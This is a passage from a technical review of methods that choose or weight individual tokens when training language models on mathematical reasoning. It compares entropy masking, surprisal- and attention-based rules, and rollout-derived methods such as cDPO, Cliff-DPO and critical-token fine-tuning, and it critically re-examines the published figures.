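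Du and colleagues conclude that overtraining on mastered tokens is a key cause of entropy collapse. The experiment does show that rewarding these tokens holds entropy down, but masking them would raise entropy even if the model weren't overtrained. Consider a 99-to-1 position where both tokens lead to a correct answer equally often. Training can do four things there:

| Token the model wrote | In a correct answer | In a wrong answer |
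|---|---|---|
| The likely one | Lowers entropy | Raises entropy |
| The unlikely one | Raises entropy | Lowers entropy |

Without a mask or clipping, these effects cancel on average. The mask in *UloRL* removes only the upper-left effect, so the other three push the entropy up. Du and colleagues found that the entropy kept rising, which they also considered a threat to stability. Their final method therefore masks mastered tokens only when a response's average entropy is below a target. This kept the entropy of all three models near the target.

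The mask that Wang and colleagues used removes all four effects at a confident position, so it doesn't change the balance in the same way. The *UloRL* experiment therefore can't explain the 2025 result. Du and colleagues report that the 30B model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.9 to 85.1 percent, but this increase can't be attributed to masking alone, because the training also allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens and included other changes.

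### Where does exploration disappear first?

If entropy collapse is the problem, it matters most where the model chooses between methods. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, argue that these branching tokens lose entropy fastest. Rewards consistently favour one branch when the choice of method decides whether an answer is correct, but rewards and penalties nearly cancel when the choice affects only the wording, so the model remains uncertain there. They describe this argument as theoretical intuition, not a proof.

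The covariance formula supports part of this explanation. If two tokens lead to success equally often, their advantages are zero and the entropy shouldn't change on average. The more their success rates differ, the faster the entropy changes, but it increases if the better token starts out less likely.

Tan and colleagues found that raising the temperature improved the share of problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved in several attempts, but not the share that Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved. This is consistent with a loss of useful alternatives after reinforcement learning. However, the two models also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show that the loss occurs at branching tokens. In Wang and colleagues' ordinary DAPO run, by contrast, entropy rose most at tokens where it was already high. DAPO's higher clipping limit may be the reason, since it protects entropy in general.

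That limit also makes exploration a less obvious explanation for the benefit of masking, because the ordinary runs already had some protection against collapse. If branching tokens lose entropy fastest, training only on high-entropy tokens doesn't prevent that loss, because the mask keeps the updates that cause it.

The higher average entropy during masked training is consistent with better exploration, but it could also be a by-product of whatever improved the model. To test this, researchers could train the 32B model on all tokens and use an entropy bonus to keep its entropy at the masked run's level. If exploration explains the gain, most of the gap between the two models should disappear.

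## Does the result hold for other models, tasks and selection rules?

Five other research groups have since trained models on high-entropy tokens only. On mathematics, they usually found a small gain over training on all tokens. The one group that also tried questions with images found no gain on them. Each group used entropy selection as a baseline for its own new method of choosing or weighting tokens, so it had little reason to look for the baseline's best settings.

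### Repeating the comparison on mathematics

In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DAPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 54,400 mathematics problems. They ran each version three times and tested it on AIME 2024. Training on the top 20 percent of tokens by entropy gave an average score of 21.38 percent, compared with 19.98 for all tokens and 16.42 for a random 20 percent. Training on the top 10 percent also did slightly better than training on all tokens, at 20.67, but training on the top 40 percent did not.

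The paper labels the spread of each set of runs as a standard deviation, but the printed values match variances. The standard deviations calculated from the individual runs are 0.62 points for ordinary training and 1.26 for entropy selection. Entropy selection's gain of 1.4 points over ordinary training is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Its lead over random selection is nearly six standard errors.

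Four other groups made similar comparisons. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base, the smallest model in the original experiment. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. *STRIDE* (Zhao, Dou and colleagues, 2026) included a Llama model that hadn't first been trained to imitate Qwen solutions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) included a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The scores below are averages over several mathematics benchmarks, except for the AIME result in the first row.

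| Source | Model | All tokens | High-entropy tokens only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B | 19.98 | 21.38 | +1.40 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.39 | 34.35 | −0.04 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | −0.51 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | −0.67 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | +0.83 |
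| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.80 | 42.18 | +0.38 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.41 | 23.97 | +0.56 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.63 | 47.27 | +0.64 |
| Cao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34.86 | 42.98 | +8.12 |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.66 | 38.80 | +0.14 |

Seven of the ten differences favour entropy selection. The median difference is +0.47 points, close to the 0.53 points Wang and colleagues found for their 8B model. The original experiment's larger gains were with its 14B and 32B models, but none of these tests used a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

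The gain of 8.12 points is large mainly because the baseline was weak. Ordinary GRPO lowered the small distilled model's average from 37.75 percent to 34.86. All six of the other entropy-based methods that Cao and colleagues tried, including a simple entropy bonus, also beat GRPO by at least three points. Masking may have protected this model from a bad training run. The run's limit of 2,048 tokens per response may have contributed to the problem.

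Short response limits could also hide a real benefit. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 20,480 tokens, and their masked models wrote longer responses. Jin, Wang and colleagues allowed 10,240 tokens on mathematics, Lv and colleagues 4,096, and Zhao and colleagues 2,048. In Lv and colleagues' tests, models trained on high-entropy tokens wrote slightly shorter responses than those trained on all tokens, at all three model sizes.

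Averages can also hide large differences between benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, entropy selection raised the score on MATH from 71.80 to 74.41 percent but lowered it on AIME from 5.83 to 1.84 percent. Wang and colleagues had found their largest gains on AIME. The two experiments are hard to compare, however. The 8B model in the original experiment scored 25 to 33 percent on AIME after ordinary training, and Li and colleagues used different training problems and accepted only answers that matched exactly in the required format.

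### How good is a random fifth?

The two groups that trained on random tokens got different results. Li and colleagues got an average of 33.70 percent training on a random fifth of the tokens, less than a point below both full training and entropy selection. On AIME, random selection scored highest of the three, at 8.12 percent. In the mathematics experiment by Jin, Wang and colleagues, training on a random fifth scored 3.6 points below full training.

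The large lead of entropy selection over random selection may be partly an artefact. When Jin, Wang and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the tokens, the score fell from 19.98 to 17.40 percent, a difference of more than five standard errors. In theory, this should have made almost no difference, because every token has the same chance of staying, so the update still points in the same direction on average and only becomes noisier. Something other than the loss of particular tokens probably weakened their random runs.

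### Questions with images

Jin, Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, on about 2,100 illustrated problems. They again used three runs and averaged the scores on five visual benchmarks. The average was 56.53 percent when they trained on all tokens, 56.24 percent with the 20 percent of tokens highest in entropy, and 56.04 percent with a random 20 percent.

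Entropy selection didn't help on visual reasoning, but its deficit of 0.29 points is only about 1.6 standard errors, too small to support the paper's claim that it "collapses." The loss was clearer with a larger training set and seven benchmarks, where entropy selection lowered the 7B model's score from 57.11 to 56.54 percent and a 3B model's from 50.02 to 48.18. Besides using images, the visual runs differed from the mathematics experiment by using far fewer problems and allowing only 2,048 tokens per response.

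The researchers' explanation is that an image can make an important token easy to predict. Suppose a diagram labels an angle as 40 degrees. The model may then write "40" with near certainty, and an entropy mask drops that token even though the solution depends on reading the label correctly. To find such tokens, the researchers compare the model's predictions with and without clear visual evidence:

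1. Have the model write a response while it sees the original image.
2. Process the same response again with a noisy version of the image.
3. At each position, measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions and the absolute difference between their entropies.
4. Combine these two measures with the token entropy into one score, and train only on the 20 percent of tokens in each response with the highest scores.

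The top fifth of tokens by entropy included 59 percent of the top fifth by divergence. A random fifth would include 20 percent, so selecting by entropy finds many of the tokens that depend on the image, but it misses about two in five.

The score, which gives the method its name, VEPO (Vision-Entropy token-selection for Policy Optimization), is

$$c_t = \Bigl[1-(1-j_t)^{0.7}(1-d_t)^{0.3}\Bigr]\,h_t$$

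where $j_t$ is the divergence, $d_t$ the difference in entropy and $h_t$ the entropy with the original image, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the response. If $j_t = 0.5$, $d_t = 0.2$ and $h_t = 0.5$, the score is 0.21. A token with the highest entropy in the response scores 0 if the noise doesn't affect its prediction at all.

VEPO scored 58.82 percent with the 7B model and 51.33 percent with the 3B model, 1.71 and 1.31 points higher than training on all tokens. Training the 7B model on the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest token scores gave only 53.60 percent. Removing entropy from the token score lowered the result by 0.93 points, while removing either visual measure lowered it by about 2.7 points.

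The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers tested 15 combinations of the exponent and the share of tokens kept, and reported the best result on the same benchmarks. The 15 combinations average 57.06 percent, almost exactly the score from training on all tokens, and only seven beat that score. At least some of the 1.71-point gain therefore probably comes from choosing the best result.

### Agents and programming

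Zhao and colleagues also tested entropy selection on tasks where a model acts in a simulated environment, such as an online shop or a household described in text. They trained on 7,160 recorded interactions. The model trained on high-entropy tokens averaged 82.8 percent over three benchmarks, and the model trained with their own method averaged 84.3 percent. But they report no DAPO or GRPO run that used all tokens, so we can't tell from these scores whether entropy selection helped.

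None of the five groups reports a test on programming. The LiveCodeBench result from Wang and colleagues therefore still lacks an independent check.

### Surprise relative to uncertainty

A token with a probability of 0.2 is an ordinary draw at an uncertain position and a surprise at a confident one, so neither entropy nor probability describes it fully. Lv and colleagues combine the two in what they call the Relative Surprisal Index:

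$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log \pi(y_t)}{H_t}$$

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and entropy is its average over all possible tokens. RSI is 0 when the token is exactly as surprising as the average draw at that position. It approaches 1 for very predictable tokens and becomes negative for surprising ones. With two possible tokens, it takes these values:

| Probabilities | RSI of the likely token | RSI of the unlikely token |
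|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.55 | −2.2 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.82 | −81 |

Training then uses only tokens between two limits. The lower limit is −6 for every model, and the upper limit is 0.95 for the 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 3B and 0.8 for the 7B. Where a model gives one token a 99% probability and another 1%, the method drops the unlikely token at every model size but keeps the likely one at 1.5B and 3B, whereas an entropy mask would drop both.

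Lv and colleagues report gains over GRPO of 2.10, 3.30 and 2.19 points for the three model sizes, but they tried three upper limits with each model and used the best. The other six combinations also beat GRPO, but by only 0.63 points on average. At 7B, the gains with upper limits of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 were 2.19, 0.08 and 1.06 points. The experiments used a single random seed, and this irregular pattern suggests that individual runs vary by a point or more.

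The same study comes close to testing whether rare slips at confident positions explain the benefit of masking. When the researchers kept the lower limit but removed the upper one, training dropped only the most surprising tokens, and the average score rose by 0.49 points at 1.5B and 0.61 at 3B. Rare slips may do some harm, but removing them at these sizes doesn't raise the score by several points.

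Training only on tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 lowered scores by 0.80, 2.37 and 2.91 points, from the smallest model to the largest. RSI selection did far better than this fixed cutoff, even at 7B, where it also drops many predictable tokens.

### How widely the model looks back

Li and colleagues measure something different from uncertainty about the next token. Before a model writes a token, its attention mechanism assigns weights to the earlier positions in the text. If $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and there are $N$ positions, the attention entropy is

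$$\frac{-\sum_j a_j \log a_j}{\log N}$$

With 1,000 earlier positions, the measure is 0.20 if the model spreads its attention evenly over four of them and 0.80 if it spreads it evenly over 250. The measure correlates only weakly with token entropy (−0.19 across about 98,000 tokens). A model can be unsure what to write next while attending to only a few earlier positions, or sure while attending to many.

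Training on only the tokens at either end of this scale worked less well than training on all tokens, which reached 34.39 percent. Using the fifth of tokens with the most concentrated attention was stable but reached only 31.72 percent. With the fifth whose attention was most widely spread, five of eight runs collapsed and the average was 22.10 percent. The three surviving runs averaged 35.80 percent, but that figure can't be compared fairly with ordinary training because it excludes the runs that collapsed.

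They therefore kept every token and changed only the weights, giving more weight to tokens with concentrated attention early in training and to tokens with widely spread attention later. The average rose to between 37.15 and 37.40 percent, depending on which of three layers supplied the attention weights. They suggest that the first phase gives the model a stable base for learning from the more volatile tokens. But the reverse order reached 36.85 percent, most of the same gain. Changing the weights during training clearly helped, but the order mattered mainly on AIME, where the original order scored 9.75 percent and the reverse 3.78 percent.

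### Comparing right and wrong responses

High entropy doesn't indicate whether a choice helped or hurt. Zhao and colleagues found that the high-entropy tokens occurring in both right and wrong traces were about equally common in each. This is expected, because when a model is choosing between "add" and "divide", the entropy is the same whichever it picks. These tokens may still be important, since the same word can help in one place and hurt in another.

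Their method, STRIDE, looks for phrases of two to five tokens that are more common in the right responses to a question than in the wrong ones. A phrase's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. If a phrase occurs in two of three right responses and one of three wrong ones, its score is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Phrases whose average entropy is below 2.5 nats get no score. For the others, training scales the score and adds it to the response's usual advantage, so a phrase can receive more or less credit than the tokens around it.

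STRIDE gained 3.10 points over GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2.95 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3.96 with Qwen3-4B-Base. But its phrase frequencies come from groups of only six responses. In a group with three right and three wrong responses, a phrase with an even chance of appearing in any response would still be more common in one set than the other 69 percent of the time. The score for a single phrase is therefore very noisy, though these errors can average out over many questions, as they do with ordinary shared credit.

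The paper's text and table also give different figures for how much each part of the method contributes. Without the entropy filter, for example, the average is 42.31 percent in the text and 41.27 percent in the table. The lower figure would put this version slightly below GRPO.

### Keeping or favouring confident tokens

Masking can leave the decline in entropy unchecked, and Cao and colleagues warn that it may also make training unstable. They instead keep all tokens and penalize changes from a reference model at low-entropy positions. The penalty is four times as strong for the tokens that contribute most to the decline in entropy. They also order the training questions, starting with those on which the model's sampled answers agree most.

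With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this combination raised the average score on six benchmarks from 38.66 to 42.21 percent, while masking reached 38.80. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the penalty, because the masked run didn't use the new order of questions.

*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* gives confident tokens more weight than uncertain ones. It multiplies each token's probability ratio by a factor that grows with the model's output score for that token. Its rationale is that the key signal comes from tokens the model relies on repeatedly, such as the operators and variable names that it predicts with high probability.

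The argument for this uses a bound on how much worse a model can perform on new questions than on its training questions. Part of the bound depends on how quickly the loss can rise when the model's weights change slightly, which the paper estimates by the size of the gradient. Unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients, so counting them less in the objective makes the estimate smaller. But halving the whole objective would also halve the gradient, without making the model any better at new questions.

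The reported gains on mathematics are 2.7 to 6.0 percent. On puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 0.42 to 0.63, and the average score for answering questions with tools rose from 13.84 to 27.29 percent. These results show that reducing the weight of unlikely tokens can help. They don't show that confident tokens provide most of the training signal, because near-certain tokens have such small gradients that they barely affect the update, even with a somewhat higher weight.

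Meng and colleagues, the Qwen Pilot Team that ran the cross-sampling tests, have proposed another weight, called divergence-weighted advantage, which scales a token's credit according to how much two versions of the model disagree at that position. This distinguishes positions where training changes the model's predictions from those where the model merely remains uncertain. But a large change isn't necessarily useful, since many of the tokens swapped in their tests looked interchangeable.

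### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it measures | Extra work | Gain over training on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | Uncertainty before the token is drawn | Almost none | −0.67 to +1.40 points on mathematics, apart from one gain of 8.12 |
| VEPO | Entropy and dependence on the image | A second pass with a noisy image | 1.31 and 1.71 points on visual benchmarks |
| RSI | Surprise relative to entropy | Almost none | 2.10 to 3.30 points |
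| Attention entropy | How widely the model spreads its attention | Reading the attention weights of one layer | 2.76 to 3.01 points |
| STRIDE | Uncertain phrases that are more common in right responses | Counting phrases within each group | 2.95 to 3.96 points |
| Penalty on low-entropy tokens | Entropy and contribution to its decline | A reference model, and sampling answers to sort the questions | 3.55 points at 7B, 9.15 at 1.5B |
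| Sharpness weighting | The model's output score for the token | Almost none | 2.7 to 6.0 percent on mathematics |

The gains in the table can't be used to rank the rules, because the models, training data and benchmarks differ. Except for the high-entropy results, every gain also comes from the group that proposed the rule, and it may not hold when another group tests it. For example, Yang and colleagues found that giving unlikely tokens lower weights helped, but when Lv and colleagues ran the published code, the method scored 0.2 to 0.3 points below ordinary GRPO at all three model sizes.

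## Can training be aimed at tokens found by resampling?

Rollouts show which choice of token was better at a given position, so training can favour that token over another. An entropy mask only shows where the model was unsure. Since 2024, several groups have built training data from rollout outcomes. Some train on one token at a time, while others reweight a whole answer or rewrite a step.

### Pairs that differ in one token

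In the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, pivotal token search supplies preference pairs for DPO. The prompt in each pair is the question plus the text up to a pivotal position, and the two answers are single tokens. The GPT-4o solution from the same report could provide a pair that prefers "(b" to "(a". Writing "(a" cut the success probability from 0.95 to 0.71, so by the averaging identity the probability after "(b" must be about 0.98.

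For the coat problem, the loss for one such pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{divide})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{divide})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{add})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{add})}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference copy, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both tokens follow the same prefix, so the softmax denominators cancel and only the gap between their output scores matters. Training raises the score of "divide", lowers the score of "add" by the same amount, and has no direct effect on any other token's score.

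At the start of training, this push is equally strong however confident the model is, but it changes the probabilities much more when the model is less confident. If training shifts the gap by 0.2 in favour of "divide", a probability of 0.60 for "add" falls to 0.55, while a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.9988.

### Comparing a model of right answers with a model of wrong ones

Lin and colleagues wanted to weight individual tokens without running rollouts at every position. Their method, contrastive estimation, trains two extra models on the model's own answers. They sampled 64 answers to each question and trained a positive model on one correct answer per question. They trained a negative model on the most common mistakes. For example, if ten wrong answers included one result three times, another twice and five others once each, they used one answer for each of the two repeated results.

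For each token $y_t$ in a wrong answer, they combined the probabilities from the positive model, $P^p$, and the negative model, $P^n$:

$$\log s_t = (1+\beta)\log P^p(y_t) - \beta \log P^n(y_t) - \log Z$$

The term $Z$ makes the scores of all possible tokens add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the value they used, $s_t$ is proportional to the square of the positive model's probability, divided by the negative model's probability. A low score means the token is typical of wrong answers. Their training method, cDPO, multiplies the contribution of each token in the rejected answer by $1-s_t$ and leaves the preferred answer unweighted.

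If there are two possible tokens at each position, the weights might look like this:

| Token in the wrong answer | Positive model | Negative model | $s_t$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| So | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The weight picks out "add" but also gives "So" half the full penalty. When the two models agree, $s_t$ is simply the token's probability, so a harmless but unusual word also gets a high weight. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the highest-weighted token is the one rollouts would select.

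The trained models were Llama-3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek-math-7B. cDPO raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 67.0 to 77.2 percent, while two versions of ordinary DPO reached 70.5 and 71.3 percent. On MATH500, cDPO raised the average from 30.1 to 33.4 percent, while the DPO versions reached 29.4 and 30.5 percent.

Much of this advantage doesn't require finding critical tokens. DPO often makes correct answers less likely along with wrong ones, because the two share many words. A method called RPO counters this by adding a term that keeps the preferred answer likely, without picking out any tokens. It averaged 75.4 percent on GSM8K and 32.3 percent on MATH500. With DeepSeek-math-7B, cDPO's lead over RPO on MATH500 was one problem out of 500.

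The weights could also help simply by reducing the overall penalty on wrong answers, since predictable tokens get weights near zero. Lin and colleagues doubled the learning rate to compensate, but they didn't try shuffling the weights or giving every rejected token the same reduced weight, either of which would show whether the positions matter.

Their compute estimate, 0.002 percent of what rollouts need, counts 78,393 forward passes to train the two models and 15,000 to score 7,500 answers. It leaves out generating the 64 sampled answers per question. At about 135 tokens each, these 480,000 answers add about 65 million passes, which raises the estimate to about 1.5 percent. That is still a large saving, and preference training needs sampled answers anyway.

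### Training at cliffs

Ko and colleagues tested single-token pairs in *Cliff Tokens*. They looked for cliffs in answers to the 7,473 GSM8K training questions, then ran 64 rollouts for each of the ten most likely tokens at every cliff. Each alternative that didn't cause a cliff became the preferred token in a pair, and the original cliff token was the rejected one. They call training on these pairs Cliff-DPO.

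They trained separately on deterministic cliffs (near-certain tokens), uncertain cliffs (the model's first choice at a less certain position) and sampled-off cliffs (a token that wasn't its first choice). Each cell gives the accuracy in percent on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 78.2 / 48.1 | 39.3 / 36.0 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 57.0 / 51.6 |
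| DPO | 83.2 / 78.4 / 47.6 | 40.8 / 35.7 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 56.6 / 52.6 |
| cDPO | 84.7 / 81.7 / 49.1 | 45.1 / 41.4 / 26.3 | 66.4 / 61.4 / 54.0 |
| Deterministic cliffs | 82.1 / 78.1 / 48.5 | 41.5 / 36.2 / 26.6 | 63.7 / 57.3 / 51.9 |
| Uncertain cliffs | 84.6 / 79.6 / 50.8 | 44.5 / 37.4 / 27.9 | 66.8 / 62.0 / 53.7 |
| Sampled-off cliffs | 83.1 / 78.3 / 49.1 | 45.6 / 40.4 / 29.6 | 66.8 / 62.9 / 54.9 |
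| All three types | 84.5 / 79.8 / 50.5 | 45.6 / 39.0 / 28.1 | 65.6 / 61.0 / 54.5 |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, Cliff-DPO training on the best single type improved the models by 2.2, 5.0 and 4.8 points, from left to right. Ordinary DPO improved them by 0.2, 1.1 and 0.7 points, and cDPO by 2.3, 4.0 and 3.9. Cliff-DPO trained on about 15,000 to 47,000 tokens, compared with about 2 to 3 million for DPO and about 3 to 7 million for cDPO.

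The comparison between DPO and cDPO doesn't isolate the effect of token weights, because the training settings also differed. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO used about 60 updates, while cDPO used about 2,300 at a learning rate 40 times as high. Cliff-DPO also used a higher learning rate than DPO for the two smaller models, although Ko and colleagues report that DPO did worse with Cliff-DPO's settings.

### Do uncertain cliffs make better training data?

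Ko and colleagues conclude that uncertain and sampled-off cliffs are more useful than deterministic ones. But the deterministic sets were also much smaller. In a further test, they cut the other sets to the same number of tokens, between 3,900 and 5,618 depending on the model. The table shows the average lead over training on deterministic cliffs, in percentage points:

| Model | Uncertain, all data | Uncertain, matched | Sampled-off, all data | Sampled-off, matched |
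|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | −0.2 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Across all six comparisons, the average lead falls from 2.6 points to 0.4. Most of the apparent difference between types therefore came from the amount of data. Ko and colleagues suggest that 3,900 tokens may have been too few for Llama-3.2-1B.

They attribute the weak results for deterministic cliffs to the model's confidence. Training on these cliffs changed the average probability of their tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points, while training on uncertain cliffs lowered the average for those tokens by up to 4.99 points. This comparison is misleading because, near 100 percent, the softmax turns a large change in a token's score into a small change in its probability. In Qwen3-0.6B, a fall of 0.06 points from about 99.9 percent cuts the token's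 odds by roughly a third, while the fall from 63.0 to 58.0 percent for uncertain cliffs cuts the odds by about a fifth. Training did move the scores, but a near-certain token needs a far larger shift before another token overtakes it.

Most deterministic cliffs are also probably false alarms, so many of these pairs would rank two tokens that are about equally good. This makes the pairs an unintended control. Training on them still raised the GSM8K scores of the two smaller models by 2.2 points each, so some of the benefit of Cliff-DPO may not depend on finding harmful tokens.

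Training on sampled-off cliffs must also have helped indirectly, through its effects at other positions. Ko and colleagues tested the models on these three benchmarks with greedy decoding, which would never have chosen a sampled-off token, so making that token less likely can't change the greedy choice at that position. The probabilities are consistent with this explanation, because in all three models, training on sampled-off cliffs lowered the probability of uncertain cliffs more than that of other sampled-off cliffs. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probabilities fell by 6.61 and 2.72 points, respectively.

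### Training on the tokens a correct answer needs

Cliff-DPO uses tokens that did damage. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, looked for tokens that a correct answer can't do without:

1. Have the model answer each GSM8K training question by greedy decoding, and keep the correct answers.
2. At each position, substitute the model's second choice and finish the answer by greedy decoding. Do the same with its third choice.
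3. Mark the original token as critical if both new answers are wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on the original answers, but calculate the loss only at critical tokens.

This selects 6.7 to 11.6 percent of the tokens. Many of them wouldn't be critical in the sense of changing the success probability. For example, after "60 / 0.75 =", the model may be almost certain to write "80". Writing "80" then changes the success probability very little, but replacing it with "75" would spoil the answer. More than 80 percent of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B were numbers. Their average entropy was 0.196 nats, compared with 0.211 for the other tokens, so an entropy mask wouldn't find them.

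Ruan and colleagues compared their selection with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, and with selecting the same share of tokens by entropy or by attention. These are average accuracies on 11 mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | All tokens | Entropy | Attention | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
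| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.3 |

Training on critical tokens gave every model its best average score, 0.5 to 3.8 points above the next-best result. The researchers tried nine combinations of batch size and learning rate and reported the best result for each method. The ranking was the same with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only small added matrices. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8 percent after training on critical tokens, compared with 46.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

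The training probably brought out abilities the model already had. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 39.6 to 59.8 percent on the competition problems of MATH after training only on grade-school problems it had already solved.

Ruan and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning makes the model more certain of every token, including those it could have replaced with others. Leaving the replaceable tokens out of training should preserve variety. In their tests, models trained on critical tokens solved more problems when allowed up to 20 attempts. These models also began reinforcement learning with higher entropy and finished it with higher accuracy.

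But a single greedy continuation is a noisy test. Suppose two substitutes are harmless, but each new continuation still has a 20 percent chance of going wrong later. If the failures are independent, both continuations fail 4 percent of the time, and the original token is wrongly counted as critical. At that rate, false alarms could make up about half of the 7.7 percent of tokens selected for Qwen2.5-7B. They would be more common for weaker models, which may be one reason Llama-3.1-8B gained so little.

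A simpler method is to train only on numbers, whether or not they are critical. For Qwen2.5-7B, this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than critical-token training. For Llama-3.1-8B, it worked much worse than either.

### Rewriting the first wrong step

These methods need the model to solve a problem at least occasionally. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, worked with problems that it almost never solves, where resampling is unlikely to find a better token. Their method, Intervention Training, corrects a whole step:

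1. Give Qwen3-4B-Instruct its own wrong solution together with a reference solution, and ask it to list the incorrect steps.
2. Have it write a replacement for the first incorrect step. Discard any replacement that contains the final answer.
3. Sample 32 continuations from the replacement, and keep it if at least one reaches the correct answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the text before the error plus the replacement, then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning.

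On 334 competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, the researchers tested whether finding the error was enough:

| Text the model continued from | Problems solved at least once | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| Text up to and including the error | 29 | 0.071% |
| Text before the error | 31 | 0.073% |
| Text before the error, plus a replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.171% |
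| Text before the error, plus a replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

Restarting just before the error made almost no difference, but the replacement made a large one, especially when the model could consult the reference solution. When a larger Qwen model wrote the replacements, the smaller model solved 101 of the problems.

Yang, Bai and colleagues describe the rise from 0.071 to 1.56 percent as a 22-fold increase, but the printed figures are inconsistent. With 32 rollouts for each of 334 problems, solving 29 problems requires at least 29 correct answers out of 10,688, or 0.27 percent, which is higher than the reported 0.071 percent. If the 1.56 percent is right, the increase was less than sixfold. The number of problems solved rose by a factor of 2.8.

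Putting the whole loss on the replacement was also a poor choice. In a test on 235 problems, the model solved 162 after training on the replacement alone and 202 when the loss also covered the text before it. Without training on that earlier text, the model may begin its solution differently, so that the correction no longer applies. Adding the rest of the successful solution to the loss lowered the number solved to 111, perhaps because imitating one ending leaves the model fewer alternatives to explore.

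After Intervention Training and reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, was nearly 14 percent higher than before. This gain includes the effect of reinforcement learning, and the test used only 40 problems, which the researchers chose by hand.

### Better places or better text?

The methods need different amounts of information and computation:

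| Method | Reference | Sampling | Extra models | Text in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal token pairs | Final answer | Rollouts at the ends of segments | None | One pair of tokens |
| cDPO | Final answer | 64 answers per question | Two fine-tuned copies | A right answer and a weighted wrong one |
| Cliff-DPO | Final answer | 64 rollouts per token, plus 64 for each alternative at a cliff | None | One pair of tokens |
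| Critical-token fine-tuning | Final answer | Two greedy continuations per token | None | Selected tokens of a right answer |
| Intervention Training | Full solution | 32 continuations per correction | Gemini, where no solution existed | A corrected step and the text before it |

Cliff-DPO trains on few tokens, but finding them takes a lot of compute. Measuring 7,473 traces would take about 4,200 GPU-hours per model, based on the average compute per trace that Ko and colleagues report for GSM1K. Ruan and colleagues needed about 24 GPU-hours to mark the critical tokens in 6,014 answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

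Their experiment is also the clearest evidence that location matters, because every version trains on the same answers and only the selected positions differ. It has no control that selects the same number of positions at random, but selecting by entropy or by attention is a reasonable substitute, and both did worse.

A second experiment by Ruan and colleagues also changed the training text. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.0 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B's answers than with the model's own, because the text was better. Training only on the critical tokens in those answers raised the score further. For OLMo2-7B, using another model's answers lowered the score by 4.7 points, and training only on their critical tokens recovered 4.8.

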